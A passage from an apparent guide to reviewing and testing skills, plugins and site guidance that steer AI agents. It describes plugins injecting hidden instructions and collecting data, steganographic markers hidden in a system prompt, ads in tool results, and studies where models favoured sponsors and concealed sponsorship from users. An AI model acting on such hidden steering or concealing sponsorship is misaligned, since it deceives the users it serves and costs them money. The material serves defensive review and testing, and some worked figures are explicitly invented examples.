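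### Whether agents follow the text

All these answers describe what a model should do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI still says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The article advises checking how the models behave in use.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines whether coding agents follow their context files, a related kind of text. The researchers collected 621 versions of these files from 268 code repositories, and 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that agents had made under them. They used a language model to extract the instructions and checked a sample of its work. Another model wrote small programs to test whether a commit complied. The researchers accepted a program only if it passed enough trial cases and agreed with at least one other independently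 written program.

Agents complied more often than not, but an average would hide that they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. This varied by type of instruction and by agent. If the same is true of site guidance, an agent that ignores a line will usually ignore it every time, so a deployer can find the problem by running a task that depends on that line a few times.

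The method could assess an instruction only if it was explicit, called for a concrete action and left visible evidence in the changed files. This allows instructions such as "Put tests in this folder" but excludes "Ask before deleting anything", because a commit looks the same whether or not the agent asked. The study therefore provides little evidence about confirmation rules, which matter most when an agent is spending money or sending messages. Compliance also doesn't prove that the file had any influence, since an agent may have put its tests in the right folder anyway.

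Controlled tests come closer to showing influence. Voria and colleagues note that in the AGENTS.md trials by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used tools named in the context file far more often than tools it left out. They also cite a benchmark that gave four agents 106 issues from repositories with rules on AI contributions, including outright bans. The user's task can conflict with these rules, as when an agent is asked to fix a bug in a repository whose owners don't accept AI-written code. Voria and colleagues take the results as a sign that agents sometimes break documented rules.

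Deployers can test confirmation rules by looking at the record of the run instead of the finished work. For each payment or submission, they can check whether the agent asked first, described the action accurately and waited for an answer. Some runs should include a site guide that tells the agent not to ask, because tests of any prohibition should sometimes give the agent a reason to break it.

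## Reviewing guidance before it is released

Tests cover only the tasks someone thought to include. If no test claim involves mileage, the tests won't expose a false line about mileage in the guidance. A reviewer reading the guidance can catch that line, and can also question whether a line that works should be there at all.

Guidance can go through three reviews before it affects a user. A company can review what its staff write for its own agent. The operator of a public directory can review packages that outsiders submit. A user or an administrator then decides whether to install a package. These reviewers have different knowledge and interests. A finance manager knows whether the $500 approval limit is right, but works for the company, which saves money when employees claim less. A directory's reviewer has no stake in the claim but can't know the limit. An administrator may know the limit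 but see only the package's name, description and scan result.

Internal review is the least visible kind of review. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed rules for other companies' submissions, but those rules don't describe how either company reviews the site guidance it writes itself, such as the domain-specific skills that sshh12 found in Claude in Chrome. The companies may still review that guidance, but a deployer who wants to copy a process has to start from the rules for outside submissions.

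### What Anthropic rejects

Anthropic runs a directory of connectors and plugins. Connectors are Anthropic's name for MCP servers that people can add to Claude, and plugins are packages that can include skills, tools and scripts. Everything in the directory must comply with Anthropic's Software Directory Policy. Anthropic has turned the policy into a checklist for connector authors, based on the most common reasons for rejection.

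The rules on tool descriptions come closest to site guidance. A description must state precisely what the tool does and when to use it, and the tool must behave that way. Anthropic rejects a description that:

- contains hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions
- promotes products or services
- tries to override system instructions
- tells Claude to behave in ways unrelated to the tool's function
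- tells Claude to use software the user didn't request, or interferes with its use of other tools
- directs Claude to an outside source for instructions on how to behave

The rule on outside sources protects the review itself, because whoever controls the source could change the instructions after Anthropic had approved the description.

Anthropic generally advises describing the tool and not telling Claude how to behave. A site guide can't follow that advice because its purpose is to tell the agent how to behave. A reviewer can still adapt the advice by asking whether each instruction relates to the user's task, instead of to a tool's function. For example, "Stop when the declaration appears" relates to the task, but "Mention our premium plan" usually doesn't.

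Anthropic also rejects a tool that can both read and change data, even if the description explains which operations are safe. Claude can use a tool's label to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and no single label fits a tool that does both.

The amount of human review varies. Anthropic scans each connector automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. It may then select connectors that seem highly useful for a slower "Verified" review, in which people test every tool. Selecting by usefulness is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, but usefulness doesn't measure risk, and a connector's tools run the same way under either label. Anthropic says connector authors must also disclose whether a connector handles sponsored content and acknowledge seven policies, including one on prompt injection.

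A site owner who wants to publish a guide as a skill has to put it in a plugin, because the directory doesn't accept skills by themselves. Anthropic scans every version of a plugin, and a reviewer has to read and clear any version for which the scan raises certain concerns. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes, though Anthropic can allow later versions to go live automatically. The old version stays available in the directory until the new one is live.

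### The plugin directory's warning

Even so, Anthropic tells people to make sure they trust a plugin before they install, update or use it. It says it doesn't control what plugins include and "cannot verify that they will work as intended or that they won't change". Both statements appear in aah-stack's *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, an undated copy of the introduction to Anthropic's directory.

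The warning still applies, though it may be older than the current checks, because a scan covers the files in one version of a plugin, not what a connected MCP server sends later.

The directory's legal terms leave most of the responsibility with the developer, who guarantees that the software complies with the policy and agrees to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from the software. Anthropic may test or remove listed software at any time but is "not obligated to monitor" it, so administrators can't assume that anyone is still checking it.

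### How OpenAI's rules compare

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. They prohibit much of what Anthropic prohibits and give more detail about competition and sales.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Rejects tool descriptions that contain them | Bans concealed behavior and makes no exception for encoded text |
| Promotion | Rejects tool descriptions that promote products or services | Bans advertisements and the promotion of upgrades |
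| Other tools | Bans interference with them | Bans text that manipulates how the model chooses or uses other plugins |
| Who can submit a plugin | Someone on an eligible plan whose GitHub account can change the plugin's code | A person or business whose identity OpenAI has verified |
| Changes to a skill | Scans each new version | Requires a new package, with its own checks and review |

OpenAI also bans descriptions that encourage the model to use a tool more broadly than the user's request calls for. That rule would suit site guidance too, since a guide that loads during an unrelated task can distract the agent.

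Skills and tools go through different checks. Every skill in a plugin must pass safety and security scans, which OpenAI says can take up to two hours. If the plugin includes an MCP server, the developer must also supply five test cases in which it should work and three in which it should decline or ask for clarification. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* tells developers to omit the test cases if the plugin contains only skills, so a site guide submitted as a skill can reach the directory without its author having to show that an agent behaves well when following it. Three negative cases are worth including in internal review too, and one could be the $700 Penfold claim without an approval number.

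After publication, OpenAI scans connected servers every day. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explains that if a developer changes a tool's description, the old description stays in use until the new one passes the checks. This addresses part of the problem in Anthropic's warning, since a server's operator can't swap in an unchecked description. But a change to what the tool returns takes effect immediately. The model is supposed to give instructions in those results no authority, so the protection depends partly on the model doing so.

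Neither company's rules would reliably catch biased directions. Suppose a hotel submits a skill that directs the agent to open the "Flexible rate" tab and choose a room. The directions are accurate, contain nothing hidden, and don't mention other hotels. OpenAI requires plugins to address the user's request directly, so a reviewer could object if the user had asked for the cheapest room, but the review takes place before any user has made a request.

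### Deciding whether to install

Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a further check for companies on its Enterprise plans. When someone uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Claude examines it and returns a pass, a warning or a failure, usually within two minutes. If the result is a warning, people can still use the skill or plugin after acknowledging a caution banner. A failure blocks it unless someone with the right permission selects "Allow anyway", an option that Anthropic is still introducing.

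The exception applies only to that version, and the next version gets a new scan. Allowing a version also removes the banner for everyone with access to it, so colleagues won't know that the scan flagged it. The administrator should tell them why the package is acceptable and what they shouldn't use it for.

Anthropic does not scan skills that were in the organization before scanning began, skills that people create with Claude, or anything shared through an MCP server. If the finance team writes the Penfold guide with Claude's help, the guide will have no scan result, which an administrator could easily mistake for a clean result.

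Anthropic also says the scan won't catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious. Most bad site guidance is probably like this. The outdated tip that a shop has operated only since 2022 would pass the scan, because nothing in it misuses the agent's access.

### Two audits of public skills

Two large audits show what reviewers might find in public collections. Both examined skills rather than site guidance. Skills are a related kind of text that often comes with scripts.

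For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. After they removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, 31,132 remained. They searched these for suspicious patterns with two automated tools, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the skills either tool had flagged. To check the method, two security researchers labeled 200 skills by hand. By their labels, about 87% of the skills the system flagged were vulnerable, and the system found about 83% of the vulnerable skills.

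Snyk (2026), a security company that sells scanning tools, used fixed rules and AI models to examine 3,984 skills from two other marketplaces. Its staff then reviewed hundreds of skills by hand.

| | Liu and colleagues | Snyk |
|---|---|---|
| Skills analyzed | 31,132 | 3,984 |
| At least one security flaw | 26.1% | 36.8% |
| Flaws in the most serious category | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| Malicious skills identified by people | 23 of the 87 riskiest | 76 |

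A security flaw is a weakness that could lead to harm, whatever the author intended. For example, a skill may install another program without specifying a version. The author may only have been careless, but if an attacker takes over that program, the next user will install the attacker's version. About half of the skills that Liu and colleagues flagged had only low-severity problems like this one.

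Liu and colleagues describe the 5.2% of skills with high-severity patterns as likely malicious, but their manual review doesn't support that description for the whole group. Only 23 of the 87 riskiest skills showed clear signs of malicious intent. The others did dangerous things that might have had an innocent explanation. The count of 23 isn't an estimate for the whole collection either, because the researchers didn't read the remaining skills as closely, and marketplaces may already have removed some of the worst ones.

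Snyk confuses flaws with malice more seriously in its headline, which reports 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills. In the body of the report, 1,467 is the number of skills with a flaw of any severity. These flaws include exposing passwords and reading outside web pages, though reading such pages is often a skill's purpose. The report gives 76 confirmed malicious payloads, or 1.9% of the skills, and Snyk detected prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub, the larger marketplace. Snyk also counted copies of a malicious skill separately if they had different names or authors.

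Malicious skills were rarer still in a larger collection. *"Do Not Mention This to the User"*, as summarized in OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Snyk scanned ClawHub around the time of a coordinated malware campaign there, which may partly explain its higher rate. More than half of the 157 came from one group of publishers. A deployer choosing a public skill should therefore consider its marketplace and publisher rather than rely on an average rate.

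Neither audit measured how often skills give misleading advice that looks harmless. Liu and colleagues came closest with a category for instructions that subtly bias an agent's decisions, such as its choice of tools. They found 26 examples in a sample of 1,218 skills, but the sample deliberately overrepresented rare problems, so the number can't be turned into a rate. Their system also didn't check whether a skill's ordinary directions were true or served the user. A low count in either audit therefore doesn't justify skipping reading a guide.

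### Why prose is harder to scan than code

A program that sends a file over the internet has to call a function that sends data. A scanner can search for the common functions of this kind, trace which file goes where, and report the exact line. But an instruction to send a file can be worded in countless ways, so a scanner has no comparable list to search for in an agent's guidance.

The meaning of a sentence also depends on facts outside the text. "Send the report to the usual address" is a routine instruction if the address belongs to the user's accountant, but following it causes a serious leak if the address belongs to a stranger. A scanner that has only the guide can't distinguish these cases.

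Language models handle context better than lists of suspicious phrases do, but they also make mistakes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, pattern matching alone found 91% of vulnerable skills, but almost three in ten of its alarms were false. Adding a language model's judgment cut the false alarms by more than half but raised the share of vulnerable skills missed from about 9% to 17%. The model was also not fully consistent, giving the same verdict in all three test runs for 94.5% of the skills.

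Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and finds things that tired people overlook, such as a password in the middle of a long file. But it can't replace a reviewer who knows the application. A scan would find nothing suspicious in the sentence "'Approved' means that the employee has received the money", and only someone who knows Penfold would see that it is false.

### OWASP's controls

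OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released version 0.5 of its list for skills in June 2026. The list rates malicious skills and supply-chain attacks as critical risks, and careless updates, poor scanning and a lack of governance as medium ones. For a company that writes its own site guides, the medium risks are probably more pressing, because its finance team is much more likely to forget an update than to add malware deliberately.

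OWASP recommends keeping an inventory of every installed skill, with its name, version, installation date, installer and latest scan result. The inventory should also include a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character will almost certainly change the hash, so the agent's program can refuse to load text that doesn't match the approved hash. This check, called pinning, is stricter than approving a version number, because someone could change the text without changing the number.

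Pinning guarantees that the agent receives the text the reviewer saw, but that text can become wrong when the app changes. If Penfold moves its "Save draft" button, the pinned guide will keep describing the old page until someone approves a correction. A company that pins its guides needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes, or staff will start looking for ways to bypass pinning.

OWASP also recommends having a person approve every update in a company setting, rescanning installed skills as scanners improve, and having a formal process for withdrawing skills. In one of its scenarios, a developer leaves the company, but a skill they installed keeps running with their credentials. Recording the installer's name wouldn't prevent this, so each guide needs a current owner who is responsible for its accuracy, and the company should name a replacement before that person leaves.

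### A review procedure for one guide

The corrected Penfold guide is short enough to review in one meeting. The reviewer needs its exact text, the address that triggers it, the general system prompt and the test results. The reviewer also needs to know where the guide appears in the prompt, because its authority depends on its position.

For each line, the reviewer asks: *If the agent follows this line exactly and the line is wrong, what happens, and to whom?* The five kinds of line call for different checks, but this question helps the reviewer decide how much checking a line deserves. It also leads to more specific questions:

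| Line | Follow-up question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the category before attaching the receipt. | Does changing the category still remove the attachment? | Anyone who tries it in Penfold |
| "Settled" means that the employee has received the money. | Could a bank still reject the payment after this? | Finance |
| A claim over $500 needs an approval number. | Does the limit apply to each receipt or the total, and what about other currencies? | Finance |
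| Use the short form unless the claim includes mileage. | Could this make anyone's payment smaller or later? | Finance, then an employee outside finance |
| Ask the user to tick the declaration and submit the claim. | What does the agent do if the user has gone home? | Whoever tests the agent |

The question about the limit shows why a reviewer should ask for details even when a line looks clear. An agent that reads "claim" as "receipt" would submit three $300 receipts without asking for approval, even if nobody had lied to it or tried to evade the rule.

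After reading the guide to the end, the reviewer looks for what is missing. The easiest way is to list every irreversible action on the site and find the line that covers each one. For example, if Penfold lets managers delete other people's drafts, the guide needs a rule about that even though no one has asked the agent to do it yet.

Two people should sign the guide. Its owner, in this case someone in finance, signs for its accuracy, and someone who doesn't report to finance signs for the employees who will depend on it. The author can be the owner but shouldn't provide both signatures. Both people sign the same hash of the guide, so any later edit cancels their approval. For a corrected menu name, one signature from someone other than the author is probably enough.

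Any of these changes should lead to a new review:

- a change to the text, including one that an agent proposes
- a new trigger, or a move to a different part of the prompt
- a change to the expenses policy or to a page that the guide describes
- a new model or agent program
- a complaint, or a harmful action by an agent that had the guide
- a new owner
- six months without a review

The six-month limit is a judgment call, and a site that changes often needs a shorter one. After a small edit, the reviewers don't need to repeat the whole review, but they should check every line that depends on the changed line. For example, if Penfold stopped offering drafts, the rule for claims over $500 would fail too, because it tells the agent to save a draft and ask for the approval number.

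Removing a guide that turns out to be dangerous also removes the rules that stop the agent at the declaration and keep it from splitting claims. The agent might do more harm without the guide than with a single bad line in it. The owner should therefore first use the program, rather than the prompt, to block the agent from submitting claims or from using Penfold at all. Then the owner can disable the guide and restart any sessions that may still have the old text.

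The previous version is a reasonable replacement only if it doesn't contain the same error. Otherwise, the owner can release a temporary guide that contains only the prohibitions and let the agent navigate the menus without instructions. The company should also tell affected employees what the agent may have done wrong, since they may need to correct claims that finance has already paid.

Withdrawing a guide from a public directory takes longer. According to Anthropic, when a developer delists a plugin, people who installed it stop receiving updates, and their copies "may be removed". Some may therefore keep the bad guide and never receive a correction. An administrator who learns of the problem should delete the company's copy without waiting for the directory, then check whether anyone has pasted its text into another guide.

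## Finding guidance that serves someone other than the user

Guidance like the hotel's directions to the "Flexible rate" tab can pass review and still cost users money. This is hidden shaping, meaning guidance that changes an agent's behavior in someone's interest without anyone telling the user.

### Hidden shaping and ordinary confidentiality

Users seldom see any guidance, so secrecy alone is weak evidence that it serves someone else. A company may have good reason to keep the address of an internal reports page private, or to stop competitors from copying a guide that took weeks to test. Two questions help distinguish such cases from hidden steering: does the guidance change the outcome against the user's interest or reasonable expectation, and could the user find out?

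| Line in the guide | Against the user's interest or expectation? | Could the user find out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reports at the internal address. | No | No | Ordinary configuration |
| Book economy class, and tell the user that company policy requires it. | Possibly | Yes | Open restriction |
| The shop has operated since 2022. (Its records now go back further.) | Yes | Not easily | Error |
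| Choose a room from the "Flexible rate" tab. | Yes, if a cheaper room would do | Only by searching the site themselves | Hidden shaping |

The answers are much the same for the outdated date and the hotel's line, but the hotel gains from its line and nobody gains from the date. Motive is hard to prove, since the hotel may have wanted to spare guests a cancellation fee. A tester should therefore establish the effect first and then ask who benefits from it.

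"Could find out" should mean that an ordinary user could learn about the line in time to act, without reverse-engineering the software. What users expect depends on whether the agent appears to work for them or for the shop.

### The Vercel plugin

Vercel, a web hosting company, publishes a plugin that helps coding agents use its platform. The plugin's text resembles site guidance because it concerns one product and loads on triggers. Vercel says a skill loads when a file name, a command, an import statement or the wording of a request matches a set pattern. The plugin uses hooks, which are scripts the agent's program runs automatically at certain points in a session.

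In April 2026, a developer named Akshay Chugh was using Claude Code on a project unrelated to Vercel when Claude asked for permission to share the text of prompts. TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'* reports that Chugh found the cause in the Vercel plugin's source code. The plugin had inserted instructions into Claude's system context to ask the question and then run shell commands that depended on the answer. Because Claude itself asked, the question looked exactly like one of Claude Code's own, and a user could easily have taken it for a request from Anthropic.

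The question described the data the plugin already collected as "anonymous usage data". At the start of every session, the plugin sent a device identifier, the operating system, the frameworks it detected and the versions of installed command-line tools. It also sent the full text of every shell command Claude ran, which could include file paths, email addresses or a password. The plugin needed the user's agreement only to collect the text of prompts.

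The plugin could detect whether a project used Vercel by checking its configuration files and dependencies, but it didn't use that check to limit what it sent. An engineer who worked on the plugin, posting on Hacker News as andrewqu, said keeping it always on was deliberate. Vercel also wanted to help people starting new projects, such as someone who asks Claude to build an AI chat app.

Someone starting a new project may not have chosen a host yet. Several commenters concluded that Vercel wanted Claude to recommend its hosting as if the idea were Claude's own. This is an inference, since Chugh's finding was about data collection. A tester could check it by running the same requests for new apps with and without the plugin and counting how often Claude recommends each host.

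andrewqu blamed the form of the question on "a real constraint" in Claude Code's plugin system and invited suggestions for a better way to ask. According to the engineer, Vercel attached only a random identifier to the data and treated silence as a refusal to share prompts. It used the data to learn, for example, which skills loaded too often. One setting turned off all data collection and left the plugin working.

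The constraint explains why the question came through Claude, but not why the plugin sent shell commands without asking, or why it collected data in unrelated projects when its own check could have prevented that. A random identifier also does little to keep users anonymous if the command sent with it contains their name. Vercel documented the off switch in the plugin's folder but didn't show it during installation, so few users would have found it in time. The collection may also have violated Anthropic's directory policy against gathering extraneous conversation data.

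After the complaints, andrewqu conceded that some of the measures were "a little aggressive" and promised clearer wording and a more visible off switch. These promises fell short of Chugh's request for no collection without consent and none outside Vercel projects.

### Hidden markers and remote text in Claude Code

In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026), the developer Thereallo described a function in Claude Code 2.1.196 that altered the line in the system prompt giving today's date. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

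*Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* reports that the change could occur only if someone had pointed Claude Code at an address other than Anthropic's own. The program then compared that address with a list of 147 domains and 11 keywords for AI labs, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". Depending on the matches, it used one of four almost identical apostrophes in "Today's". If the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, it also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. Four apostrophes and two separators make eight combinations, so the line could carry three bits of information about the user's setup.

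The evidence that this happened is strong. The program file that Thereallo examined matches the one Anthropic signed and distributed. Agentpedia, a site about AI developer tools, reports that a second developer reproduced the finding and that Anthropic acknowledged it and released a version without the code.

According to the security vendor Penligent, an Anthropic engineer described the marker as an experiment begun in March 2026 to detect unauthorized reselling and protect against distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic presumably put the marker in the prompt because resellers usually forward the prompt along with a customer's request. Ars Technica (2026) quotes Anthropic's Shihipar as saying that the company had been meaning to remove the code because its engineers had since built stronger protections. Privacy advocates replied that the code showed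 Anthropic was willing to cross lines to surveil users.

What Anthropic did with the markers is less clear. Penligent notes that Anthropic has not published a technical account of the affected versions, the processing on its servers or how long it kept the data. Some users feared for their accounts, though a custom address can be legitimate, since many companies send requests through their own gateway. The discovery doesn't show that the marker led to any bans or changed Claude's answers. On this evidence, the marker was hidden text that served the vendor, but it has not been shown to affect what the agent did.

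GitHub issue 62061 was about a feature in Claude Code 2.1.150 that could change the agent's behavior by downloading text from Anthropic's servers and appending it to the system prompt. According to *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?*, a maintainer replied that the team sometimes experiments with the system prompt to evaluate quality and avoid regressions, and gave two settings for opting out.

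The reply broadly confirms that such experiments took place, but not that any of the text worked against users. Claude Code enforces its permission rules in its code, so an added instruction couldn't remove them, though it could still influence which permitted actions Claude chose. This matters to testers mainly because two people running the same version on the same day may have different prompts.

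### Paid content in tool results

Text that favors a seller can also reach the agent in tool results. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (*Ads for Agents*, 2026) searched public MCP servers for paid advertising in November 2026. Of the 101,363 remote endpoints they could access, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of ads. That count is a minimum because another 159,724 endpoints required credentials.

Of 6,499 ads the researchers found, only 9.3% had an explicit label such as "Sponsored", and about 65% of the links hid their destination. Even a labeled ad may reach the user without its label, because the user sees only what the model passes on. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard annotation for each ad, which the agent's program could display regardless of what the model writes.

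The census leaves out software that promotes its own maker, so it wouldn't count Consensus, a research tool whose instructions, according to a second-hand report from June 2026, led Claude to pitch subscriptions. A pitch in Claude's answer doesn't by itself establish that the tool's text asked for one, because Claude may have volunteered it after reading an ordinary notice about a usage limit. Only reading the tool's text would settle the question.

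### Will a model favor a sponsor?

A biased line in a guide does harm only if the model acts on it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mild hint is enough. They gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from a few airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favor those airlines but didn't require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at a little over half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

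In another experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if it did, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. On average, models left the sponsorship out of 65% of these replies. The table gives averages for five models across types of user and reasoning settings:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship |
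|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The second column of figures covers only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the sponsor, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned the flight. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that is less likely to recommend a sponsor will also disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so checking the replies for factual errors would have missed the problem.

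A third experiment involved payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. The system prompt told the model to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, and a user in financial trouble asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of replies. The other nine models compared did so in at least 60%, even though the instruction's condition gave them a reason not to.

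In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. The payday lenders appeared in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. The lender counts come from a keyword search, so they include the rare replies that warned against a lender.

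The disclosure rates are less certain, because Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to different judges, GPT-4o found concealed sponsorship in 33% of them and an open-weight model found it in 5%. An early version of their test put concealment far too low, at 3%, because the judge was shown the model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the user.

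View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the results show only that models follow instructions, not that any deployed product steers its users. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best for the traveler. The first objection is correct, and it limits what we can conclude about existing products from the experiments. But it's still useful for someone checking a guide to know that a model will probably follow a gentle commercial hint. The tested models are also older than those deployers use now, and they chose from a list of flights instead of operating a website, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

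Adding an instruction to put the customer first doesn't reliably stop a model from favoring a sponsor. In the test by Maier and colleagues, it reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often after most such instructions, sometimes over 90% of the time, even when the prompt said to consider only the customer.

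### How to look for hidden shaping

1. **Capture the full prompt.** A deployer that runs its own agent can log exactly what it sends to the model. Claude Code can log complete requests too, but this is off by default, and the logs may contain private data and source code. Another method is to route requests through a logging server, although that can change the prompt. Claude Code's marker depended on a custom address, which is what a logging server requires. If the agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, the deployer may have to ask the vendor for the text.

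2. **Compare versions by program, not by eye.** Four kinds of apostrophe look alike on a screen, but a program that compares characters will find the difference at once. Piebald (2026) maintains a public archive of Claude Code's prompts with a record of changes across 216 versions. An archive like this makes it easy to see when Anthropic rewrote an instruction. It may still miss text that the program downloads or assembles on the user's machine, so it supplements captured prompts and doesn't replace them.

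3. **Run paired tasks with the guidance removed.** The tasks should be ones where somebody could profit from the agent's choice, such as picking a supplier or a subscription. A general quality test is likely to miss the problem. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. Each task should state what the user wants, so that the tester doesn't have to assume that the cheapest option is the best.

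4. **Compare recommendations, omissions and data sent.** A program can count which option the agent chose. Omissions require a list, made beforehand, of what the user would want to know, such as a cheaper option, a fee or a sponsorship. A person should check the replies against that list without knowing which ones came from runs with the guide. For data, the tester compares network logs from the two conditions and looks for new destinations and for personal details that the task didn't require.

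5. **Find the line responsible.** If the conditions differ, the tester removes suspicious lines one at a time and repeats the relevant tasks. Text that works only in combination with another line requires removing both.

### Testing the hotel skill

Suppose a travel company is considering the hotel's skill for its booking agent. A tester writes 100 requests, each with dates, a number of beds and a cancellation requirement, and each asking for the cheapest room that fits. Before the test, a person finds the right room for every request. The agent then does each task once with the skill and once without it, at about the same time, and stops before paying. These invented counts are the result:

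| | With the skill | Without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 14 | 22 |
| Chose a room that cost more than necessary | 28 | 13 |
| Chose such a room and told the user that a cheaper one was available | 3 | 7 |
| Sent the user's phone number to the hotel before booking | 41 | 0 |

The skill would pass an ordinary speed test, and few users would notice what it costs them. If the 15 additional overpayments in every hundred requests average $30, users pay the hotel an extra $450, or an average of $4.50 per request.

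The tester then compares the two runs of each task, one with the skill and one without. In 68 tasks the agent chose the right room both times, and in 9 it overpaid both times. Of the other 23, it overpaid only with the skill in 19 and only without it in 4. McNemar's test, the method used earlier for paired pass rates, gives (19 − 4)² ÷ 23 ≈ 9.8, or p ≈ 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

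Of the 19 rooms, 17 came from the "Flexible rate" tab, while the 4 mistakes made only without the skill had nothing in common. When the tester deletes the line about that tab and repeats the 19 tasks, the agent overpays in 3 of them.

That result isn't enough to show that the line is the cause. The tester picked those 19 tasks because the agent had done badly on them, so some would probably go better on a second attempt anyway. The tester needs to repeat them with the complete skill as well. If the agent then overpays in 15 of the 19, compared with 3 without the line, the line is very likely the cause.

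The phone numbers have a separate cause, a line in the skill that tells the agent to complete a contact form to see member prices. Nobody would notice this in a test that recorded only the chosen room. The company can delete both lines and keep the directions that save steps, provided it repeats the full test on the edited version.

The agent also told the user about a cheaper room less often when it had the skill. It did so in 3 of its 28 overpriced choices with the skill, compared with 7 of 13 without it. Users who were told could still correct the mistake. But the agent chose different rooms in the two conditions, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the skill discourages disclosure. The tester could check by giving the agent the same overpriced room in both conditions and asking it to report on the options.

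### What the test misses

If guidance loads only under certain conditions, a test that doesn't meet those conditions will miss it. The Vercel plugin was active in every project, so one developer with an unrelated project could notice it. Claude Code's marker appeared only with a custom address, so someone who tested with Anthropic's own address would have seen a normal date line. A site guide might load only on the live site, in one country or for free accounts. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) points out that regulators have the same problem, because it isn't clear how they will verify compliance when outputs differ across users and sessions.

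Remote experiments make finding such guidance a matter of luck. If a vendor sends extra text to a random 10% of accounts, one test account has a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that n independent accounts all miss it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 12% with 20 accounts and falls below 5% only with 29. Asking the vendor whether it runs such experiments takes less work. For Claude Code, a tester can also compare prompts captured with remote experiments allowed to prompts captured with them turned off.

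The invented users also need to vary, because a test with only thrifty users could miss most of the steering. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight to apparently wealthy users 64.1% of the time and to apparently poor ones 48.6% of the time. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo the user's wealth outright, and with a 1% commission, its rate was 15% for a user with $500 and 93% for one with $200,000.

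The wording of requests matters for similar reasons. Pouryousef and colleagues measured the overlap between sets of ads on MCP servers, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating a query gave an average overlap of 0.94. The overlap fell by 0.40 when the topic stayed the same but the intent changed, for example from a general question to a wish to buy. These ads arrive in tool results, so removing the guide doesn't remove them. The tester has to disconnect the server or replace its replies with recorded ones.

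A paired test also can't reveal a preference the model has without any guidance. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude and OpenAI's Codex were free to choose which company's developer tools to use in a program. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. If training caused this, deleting lines from the prompt won't change it. Running the same tasks on another company's model may expose the preference, though that model may have one of its own.

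Ordinary users usually can't remove the guidance, but they can change their request. Maier and colleagues had the user ask for a neutral table of every flight and then for the cheapest acceptable flight. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero on the OpenAI models. The drop may not be due to the table, because asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the rate on the open-weight models to 2.4%.

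If an agent's recommendation changes when the user asks this way, the user has a reason to look further, although a clearer request can change an honest recommendation too. An unchanged recommendation is weaker evidence, because an agent on a website decides which pages to open, whereas in the experiment every flight was already in the conversation. If the agent follows its guide straight to the "Flexible rate" tab, the cheaper rooms may never get into the table.

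## Keeping records and assigning responsibility

A paired test shows how a guide affects an agent now. Someone who discovers a wrong purchase months later needs to know what the agent read when it made the purchase, and the author may have rewritten the guide since.

Suppose that in September an office manager asks an agent to buy ten boxes of printer paper from Marlow, an invented office supplier. The agent chooses "Subscribe and save", which costs $380 instead of $400, and reports that it has ordered the paper. Ten more boxes arrive in October and another ten in November before the manager notices the charges, so the company has spent $760 on paper it didn't want. The company now needs someone who can find out which guidance was in the agent's prompt when it placed the order.

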